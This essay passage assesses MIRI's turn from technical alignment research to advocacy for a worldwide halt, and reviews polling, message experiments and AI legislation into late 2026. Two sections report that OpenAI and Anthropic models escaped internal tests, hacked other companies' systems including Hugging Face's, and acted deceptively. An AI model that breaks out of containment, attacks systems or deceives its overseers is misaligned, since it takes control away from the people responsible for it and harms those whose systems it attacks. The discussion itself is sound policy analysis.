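Only governments could give rival builders that assurance, and in 2023 MIRI began to ask them for it. MIRI had committed most clearly to relying on a small research team when it cut its outreach in 2013 to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Its change of course is the closest thing to a test of that strategy, although it is a single case and MIRI evaluated its own work.

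### What the research years produced

After 2013 MIRI worked mainly on what it called Agent Foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. The best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it doesn't allow for doubt about a sum nobody has worked out. Real reasoners have such doubts all the time. If nobody has calculated a certain distant digit of pi, a sensible reasoner gives each of the ten possible digits a 10 percent probability.

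Garrabrant and colleagues treated these probabilities as prices in a betting market. A contract on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 percent. They required that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the contract on the digit 7 stayed at 30 cents, for example, some trader would keep making money from the mistake. They proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement and that its prices have many of the properties people want from probabilities.

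The logical induction algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't solve the problem of giving an AI good goals. It advanced the theory of reasoning and led to the review that helped MIRI raise $3.75 million. But by then the leading companies were building AI from neural networks, and logical induction didn't give their engineers a way to make those networks safe.

In 2017 MIRI turned to more engineering-heavy research and kept most of the results private. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this work had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The secrecy may have kept dangerous knowledge from careless AI developers. But MIRI published so little that other safety researchers couldn't learn much from the failure, and outsiders still can't tell whether the ideas were bad or the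 team was too small to carry them out.

### The two estimates that changed

MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained its new direction in a January 2024 strategy update. He wrote that MIRI had changed its strategy mainly because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful that governments might act.

MIRI thought that the whole field had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most researchers were working on side questions. By the end of 2024, it described alignment research, both its own and others', as far too slow to prevent a disaster. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected human-level AI within ten years, although one expected it to take 52 years.

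This estimate depends on both how hard the problem is and how much time is left. If alignment needs forty years of work, a team can't expect to finish in nine years but could in fifty. So MIRI could lose hope of solving alignment before the companies built superintelligence and still think that people could solve it eventually.

The second estimate changed because of how people responded in 2023. In March, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House briefing. Later that year Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", their probability of a catastrophe.

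One of them was Bourgon (2023), whose *Written statement* introduced MIRI as a research nonprofit founded in 2000 that studied the technical challenges of making such AI safe. The research had not solved the problem, but it probably helped MIRI get a hearing, because a group that had only campaigned for twenty years would have had a harder time presenting itself as an expert witness.

MIRI still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in the update itself. She thought research was still MIRI's main advantage, and that officials and company leaders needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. She did not expect much regulation within the next one to three years.

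One commenter thought that MIRI had given up on the technical problem too soon. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they believed carried light, before Einstein showed that they did not need it. Progress looked impossible until the concepts changed, and then it came quickly. This is a good reason to keep some researchers working on unusual ideas, but a weaker reason to rely on them, because the breakthrough has to come before the AI is built.

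Yudkowsky and Soares, the two best-known campaigners for a halt, went further than the rest of MIRI. They believed people should not attempt alignment until they had found ways to enhance the human mind, for example by copying it into a computer. Enhancing the mind was an old transhumanist project, and they wanted to use the extra time from a halt to pursue it.

### The case for a blunt message

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications, said that MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, worldwide. MIRI believed nothing less would stop a superintelligence from destroying humanity. In the meantime, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development if they later decided to.

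In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a halt was close to hopeless, but the way companies build AI has since made one easier to imagine. A team in a basement would be almost impossible to find, but a company that needs 100,000 specialised chips is easier to find because it has to buy and house them. MIRI's governance researchers relied on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict dangerous AI development while people keep today's safe applications. The plan becomes harder to enforce if someone learns to build dangerous AI with far fewer chips.

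MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff, because they could pass laws. Many could not judge the argument alone, so MIRI also wanted to reach the people they consult, especially national security advisers used to thinking about risk. It wanted to reach the public because elected politicians try to please voters. It kept talking to technical experts partly because only they could test its arguments properly. It did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts, and did not think it had to.

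Several people advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to save MIRI's credibility for moderate proposals. She declined, mainly because she thought a milder message would not persuade anyone to take measures as drastic as a worldwide halt. She also thought that other organisations already took the diplomatic approach, that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, and that audiences were tired of political manipulation and would recognise honesty.

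The last reason depends on how much a moderate law would achieve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a softened message has a 40 percent chance of producing a law that lowers the risk of extinction by five percentage points, while a blunt one has a 2 percent chance of producing a halt that lowers it by 80 points. On average, the softened message lowers the risk by 2 points and the blunt one by 1.6. If the moderate law would achieve nothing, as MIRI feared, the blunt message is better. The people who advised diplomacy and those who rejected it could therefore have disagreed only about the value of a compromise.

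MIRI also decided to leave organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others, because it had no special talent for either. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, since his time and energy already limited what MIRI could do, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

### A slow first year

MIRI began 2024 with a communications team of two and hired three more people by the end of April. It wanted to start with durable material, such as a website and a book, that could support quick responses to the news. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the new website missed its launch dates because of trouble with developers, changes of strategy and, above all, the writing. The team made many false starts at explaining upsetting technical ideas precisely and readably.

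The staff agreed about the danger but disagreed about their audience. Senior staff knew the many ways clever readers of Less Wrong misunderstand an argument, while the new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary audiences. Each side doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. She interviewed people with different levels of knowledge about AI, and a colleague tried services for testing messages quickly.

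Media interest had also fallen since 2023, when journalists wanted more interviews than MIRI could give. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they published in 2024. When MIRI asked for donations that December, a reader complained that its review of the year contained "barely any details" of its work. A member of the communications team admitted that the team had spent much of its energy preparing, and said donors could reasonably wait. Howe wrote that in 2025 the team would publish sooner and accept some awkwardness.

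### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The largest project was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They wanted to persuade decision-makers and ordinary readers to prevent this, and MIRI (2025) explained that profit was not the goal. The book cost much more to produce and promote than it had earned.

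The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's account doesn't include the number of copies sold, and the ranking is an uncertain guide to how many new people the book reached, because some early buyers presumably already agreed with it. MIRI (2026) later told its supporters that the book might never have made the list without their help.

The endorsements are better evidence that the argument had reached a wider audience. They came from the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the economist Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general, few of whom would have attended a Singularity Summit. Journalists were divided, and some dismissed the book. One critical review, by Clara Collier in the magazine Asterisk, came up in the comments on MIRI's fundraising appeal. Collier granted that the book was more accessible than its authors' earlier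 work, but found it less coherent.

MIRI said that interviews with the two men had received millions of views, and that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. It also thought it was too early to judge the effect with confidence, which was fair, since the members of Congress may have said this out of politeness.

### Money and results in 2026

MIRI projected that it would spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. Most of the research was now on how governments could carry out a halt. Little technical alignment research remained, and the Agent Foundations team had split off in 2024.

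Before it could expand, MIRI had to find out whether donors would fund the new strategy. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, aiming for $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, which roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

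More than half of the 350 donors were new, so the publicity had probably attracted some new supporters. But the new donors gave only 38 percent of the $1.8 million, or about $700,000. Although the campaign was aimed at the general public, it still depended on a few rich donors. The fund, Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave almost nine-tenths of the whole $16.3 million.

By May 2026 MIRI was running a daily news service about AI, which it announced the next month in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). The service also covers jobs, robots and privacy, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more willing to consider the risk of extinction. This is a return to indirect outreach, with a news digest instead of a Harry Potter novel. MIRI also published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, calling for a halt, and a workshop at a major machine learning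 conference accepted six papers by its researchers. MIRI urged supporters to promote *The AI Doc*, a documentary made by others that included interviews with two MIRI staff members. The film had sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days.

Most of these figures measure activity. One exception is a survey taken before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard, which found that the talk had affected listeners' views. People who choose to attend such a talk differ from the general public, but MIRI could repeat this kind of test elsewhere. It had planned to hire someone in 2026 to measure which arguments work.

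The biggest burst of attention that year came instead from Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic. It had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Those views can't be compared directly with the book's publicity, because a glance at a post counts for less than an hour with a podcast. But Coxon had just given up a job at a leading company, which is evidence of sincerity that no professional campaigner can offer. MIRI had been making the same argument for years, and Coxon's readers were suddenly willing to hear it.

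### Whether the choice of 2013 was a mistake

MIRI's reversal doesn't show whether it should have chosen outreach in 2013. Nobody could talk to a capable AI on a phone then, and people would probably have ridiculed a demand for a worldwide moratorium. If the technical problem also looked more tractable, a small group had good reason to work on it. MIRI's estimates of the public's receptiveness and the problem's difficulty could both have been reasonable in 2013 and still have changed by 2023.

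The best argument against the earlier choice is that it left MIRI unprepared. MIRI had worried about AI longer than any other organisation, but when the public became receptive it had hardly any communications staff and spent most of the following year hiring and training them. Keeping a few people in touch with officials after 2013 would have cost little and left MIRI readier to use an opportunity it could not predict.

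One critic, commenting on MIRI's communications strategy, attacked MIRI's judgement more directly, writing that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to program a self-improving AI in a basement, had mocked the approach that led to today's neural networks, and had underrated the importance of computing power. These errors are relevant to the 2013 decision because visitors were already questioning some of them then. They may have led MIRI to choose the wrong research, but they don't show that it should have run a publicity campaign, which would have spread the same errors to more people.

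MIRI's failure also doesn't show that a large academic field would have succeeded. A larger field had grown up by 2023, and MIRI made the same complaint about it as about itself. Anyone who trusts MIRI's judgement on alignment has to conclude that neither approach was working. Doubting that judgement leaves less reason to treat MIRI's own failure as final.

### Three researchers for every advocate

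Others thought the whole field had made MIRI's old choice and kept to it for too long. Jason Green-Lowe, writing as Mass_Driver, makes the most detailed version of this argument in *We’re Not Advertising Enough (Post 3 of 6 on AI Governance)* (May 2025), part of the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied the US Congress for safety laws.

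Green-Lowe used staff pages and LinkedIn to count the people in the United States working on AI governance, the study and making of rules for AI, leaving out technical alignment researchers. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. He then tried crediting researchers with some advocacy, assuming they spent a tenth of their time on it and were half as effective as professional advocates. Two of the groups he left out also affect the result.

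| Who is included | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's main count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Researchers credited with some advocacy | About 180 | About 65 | 2.8 |
| His own ten staff added as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Three British research groups added | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every row, so the imbalance is probably real. Green-Lowe didn't publish his list of names, partly because some organisations prefer not to draw attention to their interest in catastrophic risks. He said anyone could repeat the count in a few hours.

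He explained why the ratio matters by comparing the field to a building site. A surveyor who makes a thousand builders slightly more efficient is worth employing, but if there are only two builders, the surveyor should pick up a hammer. He thinks AI companies behave recklessly because of their incentives, and that only political pressure will change those incentives. Research on governance, much of which isn't about any particular law, helps by making advocates more effective, so it achieves little when there are hardly any advocates.

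The comparison assumes that the advocates have a usable plan. If nobody knows how to verify that a rival country has stopped training AI, more lobbyists cannot make a treaty work. The right ratio also depends on how much one more researcher or advocate would add, which a head count doesn't measure. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the answer. The series opened with an appeal for donations to his organisation, which most of the field's large funders had turned down.

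*Safety concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance*, an essay from June 2024, raises a different objection to technical research. It argues that much alignment work also makes AI more capable, which shortens the time left to make it safe. If this is true, moving a researcher into advocacy helps both by adding an advocate and by reducing work that speeds up AI.

### Whether advocacy can replace research

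Even a successful campaign for a halt would leave the technical problem unsolved. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants to slow the race, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems. MIRI agrees, because it wants people to build superintelligence once they know how to do it safely. But a delay would be worth much less if all the researchers had left technical work to become lobbyists.

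Suppose 600 people have nine years to work on safety, for a total of 5,400 person-years. If 100 of them leave to join a campaign that might win ten more years, the remaining 500 will do 4,500 person-years of work if the campaign fails and 9,500 if it succeeds. On average, their leaving increases the amount of research only if it raises the chance of winning the delay by more than 18 percentage points. Recruiting new people with political experience would avoid this loss, since they would not otherwise have done the research.

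They might also be better at the job. A reader of MIRI's strategy update asked how confident it was that an organisation built for foundational research could make a difference in policy. The delays of 2024 suggest the doubt was reasonable, although the book's reception suggests such a group can learn. Green-Lowe's argument has the same problem. He wanted as many academic researchers as possible to become advocates, but he also wrote that good advocates tend to be extroverts who enjoy dealing with strangers, and that few researchers are like that.

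MIRI's certainty may be a greater handicap than its inexperience. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond forcefully and soon. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. A commenter on Less Wrong warned that such figures sound crazy to most people and give opponents an easy target. The commenter advised MIRI to explain that experts disagree widely, since even a 50 percent chance of everyone dying should alarm people.

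A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that it would be dishonest for people who are sure to say they are not, and that MIRI had never claimed to speak for science as a whole. Another critic feared that if alignment appeared to make progress over the next few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Someone who shared MIRI's outlook accepted that risk, arguing that people who turn out to be wrong should lose influence.

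MIRI could be honest about its own estimate and still tell listeners how much other experts disagree with it. It has sometimes presented its forecast as if there were no serious dispute. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, Howe compared the claim that powerful AIs will pursue goals incompatible with human survival to the fact that enough enriched uranium will start a chain reaction. Physicists can measure how much uranium that takes, but nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a superintelligence, so most listeners have to decide how much to trust the person giving the warning.

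## What public attention has done to opinion and law

MIRI went to the public because it hoped that people who understood the danger would get their governments to act. For that to work, people have to hear a warning, believe it, and care about it more than about other things they want from politicians. Politicians then have to respond, and a legislature has to pass a law. Researchers have tested the first steps with experiments and polls. The later steps are harder to study because there have been only a few relevant events, each with several possible causes.

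### How far a warning changes people's minds

Even a short warning changes what people say about AI. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to publicize existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video about the risk and estimated it again. The nonprofit's paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

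The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a second round, which tested newer items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Yudkowsky's article in TIME raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points, more than any other item. Participants also listed the three most likely causes of extinction. After an item from The Economist, 52 percent added AI to the list or moved it up, compared with about 30 percent after items from Fox News. The Observatory suggested that people are more easily persuaded by outlets they trust. But its participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and a commenter on the first study noted that 74 percent of the panel had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. More conservative readers might have been persuaded more by Fox News than by The Economist.

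Neither test had a control group. Someone who reads about extinction and then sees the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. This problem is worse in a 2025 pilot by Noah Wilson, because it asked 100 people directly whether about three minutes of reading had made them more concerned. Seventy-nine percent said yes, but a fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

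*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after Nate Soares's talk at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was already 50.5 percent before the talk, and it rose to 56.9 percent afterward. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to come, which limits what the study can show. Still, one would expect this difference between newcomers and experts if the talk was giving people new information.

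A warning may also leave people with a general dislike of AI and little understanding of the danger. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not. But the results were inconclusive on whether readers became more worried that people could lose control of AI, which is the argument's central claim. Karnofsky feared a similar outcome when he advised campaigners to explain how AI could turn on its makers.

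The best-designed of these experiments found smaller effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies of 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, with hypotheses published in advance. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised the average rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point.

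All these researchers measured opinions within minutes of the warning. The Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it did not survey its own participants again. A campaign that needs voters to remember its message at an election months later cannot rely on these results.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their studies mainly to test the charge, made by Gebru and Torres among others, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support the critics, but the result just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the study's many comparisons. In the third study, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that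 could easily be chance. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

Readers can evidently worry about two things at once. A minister planning a two-day summit has a harder choice, because time spent on extinction is not available for other topics. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Gebru and Torres were at least as concerned about those as about newspaper readers, so the experiments answer only part of their criticism.

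### Many people agree, but few make it a priority

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, which can differ from the opinion they give when asked. The gap was already large in 2023. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of Americans agreed with that year's one-sentence statement on extinction and 26 percent disagreed, most commonly because they thought other problems mattered more. In another survey by the same organisation, which Wilson cites, 72 percent of adults worried little or not at all about AI.

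By October 2025, 53 percent of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to a YouGov survey described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives the clearest measure of the gap between how many voters fear AI and how many treat it as a priority. In its poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ended on 3 June, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent, or some 60 people in the sample, who thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue.

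Other polls in 2026 found widespread unease. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 57 percent thought AI was moving too fast. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, accused the pollsters of offering false choices, such as one between helping workers and letting companies profit while eliminating jobs. The complaint is fair for such questions, but the question about speed was simpler. In October, 64 percent said the same in an AP-NORC poll, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In late September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival, though people worried much more about other people using AI to do harm.

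The Existential Risk Observatory uses a more demanding question, which asks about 300 Americans to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century and does not mention AI. The share who named AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory warns that the method is rough and that some participants do not take the questions seriously, but the last increase is larger than chance alone would usually produce in samples of this size.

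| Question to Americans in 2026 | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned about a threat to human survival? | Quinnipiac University, September | 73% yes |
| Is AI developing too fast? | Blue Rose Research, March | 57% yes |
| What could cause human extinction? (no mention of AI) | Existential Risk Observatory | 34% name AI |
| Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | Jain, May to June | 27% yes |
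| What are your two most important issues? | Jain, May to June | 6% name AI |

Poll results therefore depend heavily on the question asked. A campaigner can truthfully quote the 73 percent to a senator, but the 6 percent is a better guide to the next election. That figure predates the events of the summer and autumn, so it may well have risen since. In a discussion of the poll, Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters.

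### Extinction compared with jobs, children and corporate power

Some campaigners think they should talk about something other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about extinction last.

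Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take more interest in things they can connect to their own lives. They note that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy. They argue that the danger was not abstract to many viewers, who remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

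This method can only rank messages against one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people strongly. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not observe anyone doing so. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, because they felt retraining was their own responsibility.

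An experiment from March 2024 also casts doubt on the jobs message. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, researchers told some participants that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. Even the nearest date hardly increased their worry about losing their jobs. The two results are compatible, since people may choose a message about jobs because they already care about jobs, but learn nothing from it that changes their minds. They have to learn something new from a message about extinction, which is harder but may change their opinions more.

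Resentment of powerful companies may be another theme. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of American voters in which the two statements with the most agreement attacked AI for, among other things, helping to install a rich and powerful elite. Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation.

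A popular message may lead to the wrong law. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, said that a movement addressing everyone's concerns might drop extinction as a concern. He also thought that demands that rally supporters, such as a moratorium on data centres, often make poor policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever takes part will decide what the law says. Both may be right. A law on chatbots for children could pass quickly and do nothing about unreleased models inside companies, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

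Campaigners can also combine the themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script as they heard it. The script began with jobs, children and data centres, then moved to catastrophic risks. In the first round, it cited warnings about those risks from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

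Between the rounds, the full story of a real incident came out. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the three executives with this story, and participants stopped finding future catastrophes implausible. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that a real event persuades people who distrust the experts.

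Participants in the first round also supported six measures, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win rules of this kind without convincing anyone that AI could cause extinction. They would probably need to convince people of that to win a worldwide halt, because few people would accept such a drastic measure to deal with lost jobs or electricity bills.

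### What became of the transhumanist themes

Immortality, mind uploading and the Singularity hardly appear in these campaigns. In the Engagious tests, the opposing script came closest to these themes. It promised rapidly improving health and longevity, plentiful food and a booming economy, but respondents did not believe many of these claims. The hopes once voiced at the Singularity Summit now serve mainly as arguments against regulation, and these arguments are not very effective.

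Campaigners have moved towards the opposite language, which has little to attract transhumanists who hope to go beyond human limits. An open letter in early 2026 set out "pro-human" values, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*. In October the center's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) announced a campaign called Team Human. The complaint that AI is "dehumanizing" also scored well with the focus groups, slightly better among liberals than conservatives.

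Companies and their critics now talk about recursive self-improvement, which is much the same process as Good's older idea of an intelligence explosion. Audiences also still bring science fiction to the subject. After hearing about the Hugging Face incident, people in the focus groups mentioned *Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script included an admission that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and this seems to have given them something familiar to compare it with.

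### The 2023 letter and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in an open letter, but no leading company adopted it. Still, within months politicians were discussing whether AI could end humanity. *Big bang, low bar* reports that the question reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. *Nature*'s editors had complained that summer about "fearmongering narratives".

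At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration did not bind them to any specific action. Britain also set up a public institute to test advanced models, but this did not impose any rules on companies.

The public had little to do with the government response. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, 12 percent of Americans named AI as a possible cause of extinction in April 2023 and 15 percent a year later. That difference is small enough to be chance, even though the extinction statement, the summit and heavy press coverage all came in between. The warnings influenced officials but did not become an important issue for voters. Officials had also seen what AI could do when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and they would probably have responded in some way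 without any letter. The warnings may have affected the summit's subject more than whether governments met at all.

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law, but it is a poor example of one that a public campaign produced. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nearly two years before the letter. Negotiators strengthened its rules for general-purpose models in 2023, in response to both ChatGPT and the warnings about it.

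Direct contact with legislators seems to have worked better than publicity in Britain too. A Less Wrong essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. The team talked to them about catastrophic risk, but the essay advises against opening with extinction when speaking to the public, because a story in which everyone dies makes listeners feel powerless. It cites the Seismic Foundation's finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for that foundation, describe the same concern as steady at around 60 percent, so neither figure is strong evidence.

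### From a statement to a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the next large appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It went well beyond a pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement had over 50,000 signatures by the time the Center for AI Safety published *Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*. That paper called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

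No government adopted the prohibition, and Jain's poll seven months later showed that the statement had not made AI a leading issue for voters. But the statement may have made the demand more respectable, because a politician who wanted to ban superintelligence could now point to scientists and clergy who had also asked for a ban.

Events in the summer of 2026 did more to frighten people. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* described how models at both companies had broken out of internal tests and hacked other companies. In July, people also held nationwide protests against data centres. At the end of that month, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry, including Amodei, urged the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, and in August OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks.

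Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety executive still at Anthropic, added publicly that the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10 percent. Hundreds of people in the industry responded, some with alarm and others with doubts, according to SiliconANGLE.

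A week later Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, calling for mandatory safeguards and testing. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked that month's polling to the warnings from industry figures. The difference between the 63 percent and the previous October's 53 percent can't safely be credited to Coxon, because the polls' wording may have differed and the hacks had happened in between.

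Coxon's post and the hacks probably reinforced each other. The focus groups in August found the Hugging Face story persuasive, but most participants had never heard it before. Coxon's post reached a huge audience, and anyone who then looked into the warning could find real incidents behind it, whereas in 2023 they would have found only arguments.

The best-known bill of that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, owed less to Coxon than its timing suggests. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and the Straits Times was already reporting on it the day after Coxon's post, so they must have written most of it earlier. Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February, according to Transformer. That meeting may have influenced the bill more than any viral post did, although Sanders has long opposed the power of billionaires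 and had his own reasons to confront the AI companies.

The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee it. It goes further than most of the public wants, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, would be a priority in the next Congress.

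In September 2026 the United States still had no federal law regulating AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) reported in October that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House, which did not require Congress to pass a law. California had gone further in September 2025 by requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That law was a year old when Coxon resigned, so the surge of attention cannot have caused it.

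Public feeling did show in the November elections, which the newsletter summed up as favouring candidates who backed AI regulation. But those candidates had many issues to raise besides superintelligence. The Center for Humane Technology's campaign guide, *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, connected AI with rising prices, unemployment, children and data centres, and reported that seven in ten Americans opposed building a data centre in their area. A voter who chose such a candidate because of an electricity bill has helped to elect someone who may vote for safety rules. But that voter has not asked for a ban on superintelligence, and may not notice if the candidate does not pursue one.

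### What the attention has cost

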